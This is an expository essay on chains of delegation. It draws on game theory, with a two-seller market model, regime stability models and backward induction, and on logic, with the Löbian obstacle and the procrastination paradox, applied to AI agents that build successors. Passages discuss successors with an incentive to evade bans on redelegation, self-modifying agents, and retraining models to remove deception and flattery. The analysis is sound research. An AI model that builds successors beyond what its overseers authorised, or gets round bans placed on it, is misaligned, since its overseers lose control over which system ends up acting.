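In the two-seller model, a first agent that foresaw all three handovers would have sold for itself and kept its 16 instead of getting nothing. But foresight can also make a handover safe, because a successor that looks ahead may decide to stop.

Political economists have studied a similar problem. Rulers who share power have to consider what the people who gain it will do next, because a reform the rulers would welcome may lead to one they would hate.

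### A reform that would not last

Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2012), in *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs*, begin with an elite, a middle class and three regimes: absolutism, constitutional monarchy and democracy. The elite decides whether to change the regime under absolutism, and the middle class decides under the other two. Nobody can bind those who hold power later. The elite likes constitutional monarchy best and democracy least, while the middle class likes democracy best and absolutism least.

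Suppose the elite gets a payoff of 2 a year under absolutism, 3 under constitutional monarchy and 1 under democracy. If it introduces a constitutional monarchy, it gets 3 in the first year. The middle class then moves on to democracy, and the elite gets 1 a year from then on. Compared with keeping absolutism, the elite gains 1 in the first year and loses 1 in every later year.

Whether the elite gives up absolutism depends on its discount factor, δ, the value it puts today on a payoff of 1 next year. The later losses add up to δ + δ² + δ³ + … = δ/(1 − δ), which is less than the immediate gain of 1 only if δ is below 1/2. An elite that cares more about the future, with δ above 1/2, keeps absolutism, although both groups would prefer a constitutional monarchy.

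If the middle class were content with constitutional monarchy, the elite would reform no matter how patient it was. So absolutism is stable only because constitutional monarchy, which the elite prefers, is unstable. *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (2025) considers the same possibility for voting rules. Voters may prefer a new rule to the present one but reject it because it would lead to a third rule they like less than the present one.

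Patience makes the elite more cautious here because its members stay in the elite. *Re-evaluating De Tocqueville* (2015) examines societies in which people move between classes, and finds that fear of a slippery slope matters only when decision-makers are moderately patient. Decision-makers in these societies care about the people they expect to become and are willing to hand power to them. A first agent that keeps its original objective after handing over control has no such reason to welcome later changes.

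### Finding the stable states

Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's general theory covers any finite set of states. A state determines what everyone gets and which groups have the power to change it. Two groups with no members in common can never both have this power. The theory also rules out cycles, in which a series of changes, each welcome to those in power at the time, leads back to the original state.

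The theory then requires three things of the state in which a society ends up:

- Those in power at the start must prefer it to the present state, unless they stay where they are.
- Those in power once it is reached must not want to move on.
- No other stable state may be better for those in power at the start, provided they also prefer that state to the present one.

A step-by-step procedure finds states that meet these conditions. It starts with a state whose rulers would not prefer any other, which must be stable. It then considers the remaining states one at a time, taking each only after every state its rulers might prefer. If the rulers prefer any state already found to be stable, they move to the best such state. If they prefer only unstable states, or none, they stay.

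Democracy comes first in the example and is stable. Constitutional monarchy is unstable, because the middle class prefers democracy. Absolutism comes last and is stable, because the elite likes democracy less than absolutism, and constitutional monarchy, which it would like better, is unstable.

The procedure compares only final states and ignores what people receive before reaching them. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin proved that it correctly predicts the outcome of a game of proposals and votes if the players are patient enough. An elite with a discount factor below 1/2 is too impatient, since it reforms for one good year. In their game, each change of state also slightly lowers the players' payoffs, which stops them from moving back and forth between states they value equally.

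### Three available successors

Suppose the three successors from the one-sided chain, with bonuses of 3, 7.5 and 12, are the only ones anyone can build. The sellers choose quantities once, after the last handover, so agents care only about who ends up in control, as very patient players would. Each row of the table gives one agent's score, by its own objective, for each possible final seller.

| Agent judging the outcome | First agent sells | First successor sells | Second successor sells | Third successor sells |
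|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 16 | 18 | 13.5 | 0 |
| First successor | 28 | 36 | 40.5 | 36 |
| Second successor | 46 | 63 | 81 | 90 |
| Third successor | 64 | 90 | 121.5 | 144 |

The third successor does best by keeping control, so it is stable, and the second prefers to hand over to it.

The first successor would like the second to sell, because that would raise the first's score from 36 to 40.5. But it knows that the second would pass control to a third, leaving the first with 36 again. It gains nothing by starting the chain, so it keeps control if building a successor would lower its score even slightly.

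The first agent can therefore hand over once and earn 18. Its successor is just as aggressive as before and still wants a more aggressive seller, but the only seller it prefers to itself would not keep control.

Where control ends up depends on where it starts. If the second successor had been in charge at the start, the side would have ended up selling 12 units at no profit. In *Institutional Change and Institutional Persistence*, Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2021) describe a similar pattern in politics called "path-dependent change", in which institutions keep changing but their starting point affects the course they take.

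### Odd and even numbers of steps

If the third successor is removed, the second successor has nobody to hand control to, so it keeps it. The first successor would then hand control to the second, because doing so earns it 40.5. That would leave the first agent with 13.5, so the first agent keeps control and earns 16.

The first agent delegates when one or three successors are available, but not when there are two. The same alternation occurs whenever each agent would like control to move one step further but would rather keep it than see it move two. The last agent has no one to delegate to, so it keeps control. The agent before it delegates, because control can then move only one step. The agent before that keeps control, because its successor would delegate in turn. The same reasoning applies to each earlier agent, so the first agent delegates only if the number of available successors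 is odd.

In this market the alternation ends at three, because the third successor has no use for a fourth. Dufwenberg and Van Essen (2016), in *King of the Hill*, describe a puzzle in which it never ends. Hungry lions stand in line before a sleeping lamb. The first lion may eat the lamb, but if it does, it becomes a sleeping lamb that the next lion may eat. Each lion would most like to eat and survive, and would rather go hungry than die. A single lion eats the lamb. With two lions, the first goes hungry because the second would eat it. With three, the first can safely eat because the second will fear the third. The pattern continues as lions are added, so the lamb is eaten only if their number is odd.

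Dufwenberg and Van Essen suggest that a dictator surrounded by ambitious ministers may be in the lamb's position. They also mention a one-person case, in which Ann has to do a boring task on one of several consecutive days. Each day she would rather do it tomorrow than today, but would rather do it today than in two days' time. If she has two days, she puts the task off until the second, but if she has three, she does it at once because she knows she would put it off again the next day. Her later selves have the role of successors, and she delays on the first day only if the number of possible delays is odd.

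The three regimes allow two steps, an even number, so a patient elite does not reform. Adding a fourth regime can change this. Suppose democracy would give power to workers, who would move on to a regime that the middle class likes less than constitutional monarchy. A patient middle class would then stop at constitutional monarchy, and the elite could reform safely. The elite can benefit from the possibility of a fourth regime even if it likes that regime less than democracy.

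### What everyone has to know

This reasoning from the end of a sequence to its beginning is called backward induction, and it depends on what agents know about one another. With three successors available, the second successor must see that the third will keep control. The first successor must know that the second sees this, and the first agent must know that the first successor knows it. They must also all have the same menu of possible successors in mind.

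The result can reverse if one agent miscounts the successors. Suppose the first successor doesn't know about the third. It hands control to the second, expecting a score of 40.5, but the second then hands over to the third, and the first agent earns nothing. If instead the first agent doesn't know about the third successor, it thinks there are only two, so it keeps control and misses a gain of 2.

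Since the possible loss is 16 and the possible gain is 2, the first agent should hand over only if it is more than eight-ninths sure that the first successor will stop. Dufwenberg and Van Essen make a similar calculation for a game based on the lions, in which players try to become king of a hill. A player gets 8 for ending the game as king, 4 for never becoming king and nothing for losing the crown. If the players move one at a time, following the prediction is a player's best choice as long as each other player follows it at least half the time. If three players can all try to seize the hill at once, each must follow it about 77% of the time, because more people could make a damaging mistake.

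Some economists object to backward induction in games where players move repeatedly. Once a player has made a move that the theory rules out, others have reason to doubt that the player will follow the theory later. Dufwenberg and Van Essen explain that this objection does not apply when each player moves only once. An agent that hands over control for good also moves only once, so a chain of such handovers is a favourable case for backward induction.

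People often fail to reason this way, even in favourable cases. When Dufwenberg and Van Essen had people play in a line of four, only 4 of 21 inexperienced subjects made all the predicted choices. *High-Stakes Failures of Backward Induction* (Klein Teeselink, van Dolder and colleagues, 2022) found failures among contestants on the American game show *The Price Is Right*, many of whom seemed to think only about beating the next contestant. A successor that looked only one step ahead would make the same mistake that ruined the first agent in the original chain.

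The outcome depends on the exact menu of successors as well as its length. Suppose the third successor has a bonus of 10.5 instead of 12, and so sells 11 units. The second successor still hands over to it. The first successor now hands over too, because it scores 38.5 if the chain runs to the end, which is better than 36. The first agent would then earn only 5.5, so it refuses to delegate. Lowering the last successor's bonus has made the first handover unsafe, even though the number of steps is still odd.

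In *Backward Induction is not Robust*, Brams and Kilgour (1998) make a related criticism using truels, or three-person duels. The outcome of a truel can depend on whether the number of rounds is odd or even and on whether the players are sure when it will end. A prediction this sensitive is useful only to someone who knows exactly how many steps are possible.

### When builders can choose any objective

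The odd-or-even result also depends on a fixed menu of objectives. If builders can choose any objective and everyone knows how many links there will be, the first agent earns 18 whether that number is odd or even.

Suppose instead that agents can hand over control as often as they like, with a very small penalty each time, and that all successors are open. The procedure for finding stable states still gives an answer, according to a new calculation.

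An agent that would sell x units by itself scores q(3x − q)/2 if its successor sells q units and q is at most 12. This is more than the x² it would score by selling x units itself whenever q is between x and 2x. An agent that would sell 12 units is stable, because its counterpart has no output left to cut. An agent that would sell more than 6 but fewer than 12 units is unstable, because it prefers a successor that sells 12.

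An agent that would sell exactly 6 is indifferent between 6 and 12. It would prefer any amount in between, but any seller it appointed to sell such an amount would delegate again, leading to sales of 12, so it does not delegate. The first agent, which would sell 4 by itself, can therefore safely appoint a seller of 6 and earn 18.

The seller of 6 units is the successor with a bonus of 3. It was not a fixed point in the earlier analysis, because it would hand control to a seller of 9 if that seller would keep control. Here it keeps control itself because no open successor would. If it could build a closed successor, it would build a closed seller of 9, and the first agent would earn 13.5. Being able to close a successor therefore helps the first agent, but can hurt it if the successor is able to do the same.

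The first agent must also get the bonus almost exactly right. With a bonus of 3.3, the successor would score 38.4 by selling 6.2 units, or 39.6 by letting the chain run to 12 units. It would therefore hand over unless doing so cost more than about 1.2, and if it handed over, the first agent would earn nothing.

Conditions can also change after the handover. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2015), in *Political Economy in a Changing World*, extend their theory to societies in which payoffs and political power change at random. In the two-seller model, suppose the counterpart's unit cost rises by 1 just after the first agent has appointed the successor with a bonus of 3. The counterpart now leaves the market once its rival sells 11 units. The successor scores 44 if it appoints a seller of 11 units and 40.1 if it stays, so it hands over. The first agent then earns 11, whereas it would have earned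 18.8 at the counterpart's new cost without a successor.

### Clauses that forbid further change

The elite could try to make constitutional monarchy last by adding a clause that bans any later change of regime. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin discuss how to design more stable institutions, but in their theory such a clause has no force of its own. A constitution with the clause is another state, and whether it lasts depends on who has the power to leave it. If the middle class can repeal the clause, it will do so and then introduce democracy. A clause that required the elite's consent to any change would work if the middle class obeyed it, but the middle class would gain by ignoring it and may be able to do so once it holds power.

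But like an aversion to redelegation, such a clause can be worth having even if it sometimes fails. Suppose the middle class has some chance of overturning the clause in each year after the reform. With the payoffs above, the elite gains 1 in every year the clause survives and loses 1 in every year after it fails. Reform then benefits the elite if the yearly chance of failure is below (1 − δ)/δ. This limit is about 11% when δ is 0.9 and about 1% when δ is 0.99. A more patient elite needs a more reliable clause because it cares more about the many years after the clause is eventually overturned.

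A clause can be much weaker if it is tested only once. If the middle class can overturn it only in the year after the reform, even a very patient elite will reform as long as the clause is more likely than not to survive. Likewise, a ban on redelegation is more useful to a first agent if its successor has only one chance to break it than if the successor can reconsider it before every contest.

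## What each further handover costs

The handovers considered so far have cost nothing apart from small penalties that break ties. A large cost can stop a chain of handovers, depending on who counts it as a cost.

Suppose only one side can delegate. A first agent that knows the length of its chain earns 16 with no links and 18 with one or two, so the second link adds nothing. If links cost anything, it wants at most one.

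The first agent's successors measure gains by their own objectives. When each builder expects its successor to keep control, the three links are worth 2, 4.5 and 9 to the agents that build them. So if every link costs the same and the first is worth building, the next two are as well. At a cost of 1.9 per link, the first agent expects a net gain of 0.1, the first successor 2.6 and the second successor 7.1. The agents therefore build all three links, which leaves the side with no profit. If the first agent has to bear the cost of all three, it loses 5.7.

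A cost above 2 keeps the chain from starting, but no constant cost stops it after one link. The builders' scores before they delegate are 16, 36 and 81, each 2.25 times the one before. The first two links each add an eighth to the builder's score, a gain of 2 and then 4.5. To stop the chain after one link, the first link would have to cost less than 2 and the second more than 4.5, for example 1.9 and then 4.6, so the cost would have to rise by a factor of more than 2.25.

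### Who pays for the next successor

These comparisons assume that every builder subtracts the cost from its own score one for one. This is reasonable if the successor's objective is true profit plus a bonus and the money comes out of profit. It may be wrong if the successor has to pay for its deputy itself.

Bose and Gupta (2012), in *Managerial delegation in multimarket oligopoly*, assume that a manager's pay is a fixed sum plus a share of the score that the owner wants the manager to maximise. The size of the share doesn't affect how much the manager sells, but it does affect what the manager would spend on a deputy. Suppose each link costs 1 and the first successor receives 10% of its score. Redelegating raises the score by 4.5 but the successor's pay by only 0.45, so the successor won't redelegate if it has to pay for the deputy itself. The first agent will still pay for the first link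 because it keeps the whole gain of 2. It can lower the successor's fixed pay so that the successor costs no more overall than an ordinary manager. A first agent can therefore stop the chain after one link by making its successor pay for the next one, provided nobody else will fund it.

### When both sides decide whether to build

Now suppose each first agent can build one successor, at the same cost, and both decide whether to build before either chooses an objective. Before that cost, each earns 16 if neither builds and 11.52 if both do. If only one builds, it earns 18 and its rival earns 9. Building therefore raises an agent's earnings before the cost by 2 if its rival does not build and by 2.52 if its rival does.

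If a successor costs less than 2, both first agents build one, and if it costs more than 2.52, neither does. Between those figures, each does best by copying the other, so either both build or neither does. They are much better off if neither builds, earning 16 each instead of at most 9.52, but a first agent that expects its rival to build will build too. At a cost of 2.26, it should build if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do so.

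Building a successor is worth more when the rival also builds one, because the decision affects the bonus the rival chooses. The rival gives its successor a bonus of 3 if that successor will face an ordinary seller, but only 2.4 if it will face another successor.

Once both first agents have built, every score in their successors' contest is 1.44 times as large, so the successors' thresholds are 2.88 and 3.63 if each expects the next link to be the last. Any cost low enough for both first agents to build is therefore too low to stop their successors from building again.

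### Why only one side might build

Basu (1995), in *Stackelberg equilibrium in oligopoly*, added the decision to hire a manager to a two-firm model and found that the outcome may be the Stackelberg one, even if hiring costs both owners the same. Lambertini (1998), in *Extended Games Played by Managerial Firms*, explains that in this case only one firm delegates.

That cannot happen with two identical sellers who decide in the order above, because if the cost is low enough for one first agent to build alone, it is also low enough for the other to follow. But according to *Managerial Incentives and Stackelberg Equilibria in Oligopoly* (Scrimitore, 2010), the firm that hires in Basu's model is the more efficient one.

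A new calculation shows that a difference in efficiency can lead only one seller to build a successor. Suppose the second seller's unit cost is 1 higher than the first's. Building a successor is then worth 2.35 to the first seller if the second does not build, and 3.43 if it does. For the second seller, it is worth 1.39 if the first does not build, and 1.42 if it does. If a successor costs between 1.42 and 2.35, only the more efficient seller builds. A unit-cost gap of about 0.34 is enough to create such a range.

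Only one of two identical sellers can also end up building a successor if each chooses whether to build and what bonus to set in one step, without seeing the other's decision. A first agent then cannot lower its rival's bonus by building. If the rival has built with a bonus of 3, building raises the agent's earnings only from 9 to 10.125. If both have built with bonuses of 2.4, either would lose only 1.28 by not having a successor. So when a successor costs between 1.28 and 2, exactly one side builds, though the model does not determine which.

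| Cost of a successor | Identical sellers, decision to build comes first | Identical sellers, decision and bonus together | Unequal sellers, decision to build comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | both build | both build | both build |
| 1.2 | both build | both or one | both build |
| 1.6 | both build | one builds | the more efficient one builds |
| 2.2 | both or neither | neither builds | the more efficient one builds |
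| 3 | neither builds | neither builds | neither builds |

Fanti and Scrimitore (2017), in *Hiring a manager or not?*, call one-sided outcomes "rather uncommon" in research on delegation and associate Basu's with a moderate hiring cost. They also found one-sided outcomes without any hiring cost, in a market where one firm sells its rival an input the rival needs.

These models determine whether an owner hires a manager, but they don't consider whether that manager would hire another. With identical sellers, a lone successor with a bonus of 3 would gain 4.5 by delegating again, so a cost between 1.28 and 2 would not deter it.

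### Markets where a small cost is enough

The thresholds also depend on the market. Bose and Gupta studied a chain store that sells in two towns and has an independent rival in each. When managers are cheap enough, all three stores hire one. As the cost rises, the chain store stops hiring first, then one independent, then the other. No store hires a manager who costs more than about 2% of what an independent earns when no store has a manager. In the two-seller model, a lone builder can spend up to 12.5% of its original profit. The stores have less to gain partly because their production costs rise faster than their output, which makes aggressive selling expensive.

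In some markets the first agent gains nothing by delegating alone, so any cost stops the chain before it starts. Delbono and Lambertini (2023), in *Stackelberg leadership and managerial delegation under hyperbolic demand*, assume that buyers spend the same total amount whatever the price. If two identical sellers are at their ordinary equilibrium and one slightly changes its output, the other's best output hardly moves, so delegating alone brings no gain. With a third seller, there is a gain again, and if every unit costs the same to produce, that gain is one eighth of profit, as in the two-seller model.

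### Building a successor and proving what it will do

For AI systems, building a successor may be the less demanding part of a handover. Neither of the methods that worked well in the tests of surrogate goals required training a new model from scratch. If a system can produce a modified successor this way, the resources needed to build one are unlikely to stop a chain of handovers in a high-stakes contest.

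Commitment is also harder when a successor is easy to modify, because a counterpart that has inspected the successor needs some assurance that nobody will modify it afterwards. Commitment therefore depends on how easy it is to prove what the successor will do, and how hard it is to change the successor after that.

Who pays for the proof also matters. Morgan and Vardy (2013) showed that Vardy's earlier finding about the cost of observing a first mover holds in many standard games, including Stackelberg's. In the two-seller model, charging the counterpart even a small inspection fee would return both sides to 4 units each. But if the first agent paid for a public inspection that the counterpart could see for free, the agent could spend almost 2 units and still come out ahead. Morgan and Vardy also found that commitment regains its value if players are not fully rational, so a small fee may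 do less damage in practice.

A first agent could use this to stop the chain. Suppose it pays for a public inspection of its successor, but the counterpart would have to pay to inspect anyone the successor appoints. The counterpart would not pay, so a second handover would help the successor no more than a secret one. However, the successor would be willing to spend up to 4.5 on building another successor and having it publicly inspected, so the first agent would have to prevent it from doing so.

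### Errors in passing on an objective

A builder may also fail to give its successor the objective it intended. Suppose each transfer has a 95% chance of success, failures are independent, and nobody corrects them. The chance that five transfers all succeed is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. After fourteen transfers, it is below half. Control in large organisations similarly weakens with each layer of management that instructions pass through.

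Small errors do little harm if the successor keeps control. A bonus of 2 or 4 instead of 3 lowers the first agent's profit from 18 to 17.78. But suppose a failed handover produces a successor that earns its builder nothing. If the first agent knows how many handovers there will be, it expects to earn 17.1 with one, 16.2 with two and 15.4 with three. It would earn 16 by selling for itself, so it would rather do that than accept three handovers.

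The same 5% failure rate does not deter the successors. If each builder expects the next link to be the last, the first two links are worth building as long as the chance of failure is below about 11%, and the third as long as it is below 10%, so all three builders go ahead.

Retraining an AI model can leave unwanted behaviour only partly corrected. In August 2026, Anthropic reported on AI agents that retrained models to correct ten kinds of unwanted behaviour, including flattery and deception. The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the original model's safety score and a perfect one, depending on the behaviour. For deception in Gemma-2-2B, a small model, they closed 85% on average, and in one run they made more than 150 attempts. Methods proposed by six experienced researchers closed 20% on average. These figures measure behaviour on tests, not the chance that a transfer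 succeeds, but they suggest that a builder may need many attempts to get close to the successor it wants.

### A penalty on long chains of votes

In liquid democracy, people can cast their own vote or give it to someone else, who can pass it on. *Generalizing Liquid Democracy to Multi-Agent Delegation* (Bersetche, 2022) studies a version in which voters can also split their votes and a fixed fraction of a vote is lost at each step. If the loss is 5%, a vote that passes through five links keeps about 77% of its weight, which is the same arithmetic as for errors.

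Bersetche proved that with any such loss, however small, the voters have a pure-strategy equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing how they divide their vote. Without the loss, they may have no such equilibrium. In Bersetche's example, which has two voters, the first voter would most like their own vote to be wasted and would least like the second voter to cast it. The second voter would most like the first voter to cast the second's vote and would least like that vote to be wasted.

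If the first voter keeps their vote, the second gives theirs to the first. The first then does better by giving their own vote to the second, so that both votes circulate without being cast. The second can prevent this by keeping even a tiny share of each vote that arrives, because the votes keep coming back until the second has cast all of them. But then the first voter wants their vote back, and the sequence starts again.

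If some voting weight is lost at each step, this sudden jump disappears, because a voter who keeps only a tiny share collects very little before the votes are gone. By a new calculation, with a 5% loss per step, the example has an equilibrium in which each voter keeps about 10% of their vote and passes on the rest.

As in a chain of successors, whoever receives control can pass it on. But voters choose among existing people with their own preferences, while a builder chooses its successor's objective. Nobody delegates votes to look more committed, because no outside counterpart responds to who ends up with them. The sellers' chain also reaches a stable state without any penalty, though that state is bad for the first agent. Bersetche's theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists, but voters may still delegate heavily in it. In the example, both give away about nine tenths of their votes.

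## Deadlines, and chains with no last member

A handover also takes time. Suppose the two sellers must fix their quantities in ten days, and each handover takes three days, one to build a successor and two for the counterpart to inspect it, so only three handovers fit. The agent that takes control on day nine could build another successor, but the counterpart could not inspect it before the quantities are fixed, and a secret handover gains nothing. Everyone can work backwards from this third successor. If only one side delegates, the first two successors are faithful, the third has a bonus of 3, and the first agent earns 18.

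The first agent can also use the deadline to make its successor the last in the chain. If it starts the handover on day five, its successor takes control on day eight, too late to delegate again where the counterpart can see it. The first agent can then safely give this successor the bonus of 3 without banning redelegation or building in an aversion to it.

Starting too early is the worse mistake. A first agent that runs out of time sells for itself and earns 16, 2 less than it hoped for. If it starts so early that its successor has time to add one more link, it earns 13.5, or 4.5 less than it hoped for. An agent that is unsure how long a handover takes should lean towards starting late, or choose a smaller bonus. By a new calculation, if there is an even chance that its successor will have time for exactly one more link, the best bonus is 0.92 and the first agent expects to earn 17.31. This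 bonus falls between 3, the best for a last successor, and zero, the best for the one before it. Even at the least favourable odds, a 40% chance of another link, the first agent expects to earn 17.28.

When both sides delegate, a close deadline helps both first agents. Each earns 11.52 if each side has time for one link and 7.11 if each has time for three, so faster ways of building and inspecting successors leave both worse off. Neither can safely wait until the last moment, because a rival that uses the spare time to add a link to the front of its chain earns 12 and leaves the other side with 8.

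Slowness can even be an advantage. Suppose one side needs three days for a handover and the other needs one. If the slow side's successor takes over with two days left, it is closed because it has too little time for another handover, while the fast side can still appoint someone. If the fast side has appointed nobody before then, the slow side matches the closed side in the earlier comparison, so its first agent earns 12 and the fast side earns 8.

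### When changing course gets more expensive

A deadline can create commitment even without a successor. Caruana and Einav (2008), in *A Theory of Endogenous Commitment*, model players who announce what they will do on a fixed final date. They can change their announcements as often as they like, but the penalty for each change grows as the date approaches, until no change is worth making. Apart from the penalties for their own changes, players' payoffs depend only on the final actions.

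In their main example, a firm is thinking of entering a market that an incumbent already occupies. The table gives the incumbent's payoff first.

| | Entrant enters | Entrant stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Incumbent fights** | 2 and −10 | 10 and 0 |
| **Incumbent does not fight** | 5 and 3 | 12 and 0 |

Play runs from time 0 to time 20, and a player who makes a change at time t loses t from their payoff. After time 10 nobody makes a change, because no change could gain a player more than 10. Between times 5 and 10, an entrant facing a fight would still leave, but any change by the incumbent would lose it more than it gained.

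Suppose that just before time 5 the entrant is in the market and the incumbent is not fighting. If the incumbent does nothing, it gets 5. If it starts to fight, it pays slightly less than 5, but the entrant leaves and the incumbent collects 10, which leaves it with slightly more than 5. It would therefore fight. The entrant foresees this and stays out from the beginning, so the incumbent earns 12 without ever fighting. In a game where each firm moves once, the incumbent would earn only 10 if it moved first and committed to fighting, and 5 if the entrant moved first.

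Caruana and Einav proved that when two players have two actions each, the outcome is unique for almost all payoffs. The outcome also doesn't depend on who moves when, as long as both players can revise their plans often enough. With some further restrictions on the costs, this independence extends to two players with any finite number of actions. It doesn't generally hold for three or more players, because who has the next chance to move can then matter.

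The payoffs and the costs of changing determine who gets to commit. When the entrant is in the market and the incumbent is fighting, the incumbent would gain 3 by backing down and the entrant would gain 10. Both face the same costs, so the incumbent is stuck from time 3 and the entrant from time 10. The player with less to gain from backing down is stuck first and wins the standoff, much as the slower builder does in the contest between successors.

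A player may also take up a position only to abandon it later. In another of their examples, the first player chooses Up or Down and the second chooses Left or Right.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 13 and 3 | 1 and 10 |
| **Down** | 0 and 5 | 0 and 0 |

The first player always does better with Up but starts with Down. The second player's best reply to Down is Left. If the first player moved to Up straight away, the second would gain 7 by moving to Right. The first player therefore waits until changing moves reduces a player's payoff by 7, then moves to Up. It finishes with 13 − 7 = 6, but would have earned 1 by playing Up throughout.

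In the two-seller model, a rising cost of dismissal could replace the assumption that the first agent cannot dismiss its successor. Once the counterpart has settled on 3 units, dismissing the successor would gain the first agent 2.25, so it would keep the successor if dismissal cost more than that by then. The first agent might not need a successor. It could announce 6 units itself if the cost of cutting back to 4.5 rose above 2.25 while the counterpart could still adjust.

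Rising costs are less effective at preventing redelegation when handovers are quick. The first agent will accept a cost of at most 2 for a link, while its successor will accept up to 4.5, so the cost stops the chain after one link only if it rises above 4.5 before the first handover is complete.

### If no link is last

Without a deadline, foresight can produce a different failure. Suppose the sellers don't meet until the first agent's side has appointed a closed seller, and waiting doesn't reduce anyone's payoff. A faithful agent can appoint a closed seller with a bonus of 3 or hand control to another faithful agent with the same two options. The first agent gets 18 either way, as long as somebody eventually appoints the closed seller.

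In a one-sided chain of known length, every agent but the last builder passes on its own objective, so the committed seller is always the last successor, whether the chain has three successors or a hundred. If the chain has no last link, there is no last builder. If every agent still leaves the commitment to the last builder, no agent builds the committed seller and the side never sells anything. This is a new inference from the two-seller model, not a published result.

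An agent that correctly predicted this endless delay would itself appoint the closed seller, since 18 is better than nothing. The delay can continue only if each agent wrongly believes that a later one will act. Researchers at MIRI showed how even careful agents could reach this belief by proof.

### The button that nobody presses

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe an agent that wants someone to press a certain button and doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, its successor at the next step is an exact copy of it in the same situation.

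1. Suppose it does not press the button now.
2. Its successor will then either press the button or find a proof that the button will be pressed later anyway.
3. Whatever the successor proves is true, so the button will be pressed in either case.
4. It is therefore fine not to press the button now.

The agent does nothing, and so does every agent after it. Yudkowsky called this the procrastination paradox in 2013. Each agent's confidence that someone will press the button depends on the next agent's confidence, and none of that confidence depends on anyone pressing it. The same reasoning applies to the faithful sellers if "press the button" becomes "appoint the closed seller".

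### Why an agent cannot certify its equal

An agent that relies on proof usually cannot take the third step of that argument, though the step looks harmless. Fallenstein and Soares consider an agent with a safe default action and a component that suggests alternatives. The agent doesn't trust this component, so it accepts a suggestion only with a proof that the alternative is at least as good as the default. Suppose the component suggests building a successor that works the same way. To accept, the agent has to prove that anything its successor proves is true.

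If the successor uses the same proof system, the agent would be proving that everything it can prove is true, including the claim that it can never prove a contradiction. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove this about itself. Löb's theorem, from 1955, is stricter, because it implies that such a system can prove "if this claim is provable, then it is true" only when it can prove the claim itself. The agent would therefore have to check each of its successor's decisions in advance, leaving little for the successor to do.

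Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle. Adding self-trust as an assumption does not help, because it makes the system inconsistent and so able to prove anything, including that a terrible action is as good as the default.

The agent can certify a successor that uses a weaker proof system than its own. Suppose system 0 is ordinary set theory. System 1 adds the assumption that whatever system 0 proves is true, system 2 adds the same assumption about system 1, and so on. An agent that uses system 7 can certify a successor that uses system 6. After seven such handovers the chain reaches system 0, and the same argument cannot justify another handover.

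This is a serious limit for an agent that wants to keep improving itself, but it also makes the agent press the button. Fallenstein and Soares point out that an agent using ordinary set theory presses the button because it cannot prove that waiting is safe. An agent that starts with system 7 can delay for at most seven steps. If a chain of sellers ran down in the same way, it would have a last builder, which would have to appoint the committed seller.

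### Endless chains of trust

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also constructed an endless sequence of proof systems where each proves that everything provable in the next is true. Fallenstein notes in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* that these systems are consistent but prove some false statements.

The button example shows why full trust has this effect. Suppose each agent in an endless line has one of these systems and presses the button only if it finds no proof that a later agent will. Every agent can carry out the third step of the paradox, because it trusts the next agent's system. Every agent therefore proves that a later one will press the button, so none of them presses it, and all of these proofs have false conclusions.

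Fallenstein's note gives a different endless sequence, based on joint work with Paul Christiano, in which all the systems prove only true statements. Each system proves only that the next is consistent. Logicians can number all possible proofs, and system n assumes that if proof number n does not derive a contradiction from set theory, then system n + 1 is consistent. A mechanical check settles the condition for any particular n, so system n can prove that its successor is consistent. But it cannot settle the condition for every n at once, since that would amount to proving that set theory is consistent. It therefore cannot make a general claim about all later systems, which would lead back to the Löbian obstacle.

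For some goals, it is enough to know that a successor's proof system is consistent. Suppose the system proves that the world will never be destroyed, but the world is destroyed at some definite time. The system could in principle confirm the destruction by calculation, which would contradict its proof, so a consistent system cannot prove such a claim if it is false. This argument works for any goal whose failure would show up at a definite time. It doesn't work for a goal like "someone presses the button eventually", because there is no moment at which that goal has failed.

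The two kinds of goal also arise in a chain of handovers. With this method, a first agent could hope to certify that an endless line of successors will never sell more than 6 units, but it could not certify that one of them will some day appoint the committed seller.

Fallenstein and Soares extend the method by discounting later rewards, so that rewards after a distant enough date can add very little. An agent can then compare a successor with its default action over finite stretches of time, and can justify rewriting itself indefinitely. Discounting also gives each agent a reason to act now. If a seller values profit 1% less for each further handover it has to wait, appointing the closed seller now is worth 18 and leaving it to the next agent is worth 17.82. A small chance that each handover will fail has a similar effect.

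A fixed horizon stops the regress more simply, since the last agent has nobody left to rely on. The horizon could be a countdown instead of a date. The first agent would give its successor a number and require each successor to pass on a smaller one, so the chain would have to end when the numbers ran out. But a successor would have the same reason to evade this rule as to evade any other ban on redelegation.

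The literal paradox can't arise in practice, because no real chain is endless. But an agent with a distant or unknown deadline can still put off a task many times, because its reason for waiting is the same at each step. Fallenstein and Soares admit that formal proof is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world. They defend their model by arguing that proof is a natural tool for reasoning about a successor's source code, and that similar problems may appear in systems that don't use proofs.

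### What probabilities change

An agent that assigns probabilities avoids the Löbian obstacle, at least in its original form. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, and they build on this observation in their own theorems about agents that do not modify themselves.

*Logical Induction* (2016) describes a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims and revises them as it thinks longer. Its current estimate of a quantity is roughly the estimate it expects to have later. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains that if this reasoner learned it would one day consider a claim more than 90% likely, it would consider the claim at least 90% likely now. It can therefore rely on its future conclusions before it has worked them out.

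Replacing proof with probabilities does not remove the procrastination paradox. Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz designed a probabilistic system partly to get round the Löbian obstacle, and Fallenstein found that the paradox arises in it in almost the same form. The agent no longer needs a proof that its successor is right, but it can still be confident that a later agent will press the button even though none will. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids proof in a different way, by requiring only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period.

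### Trusting a successor and gaining from it

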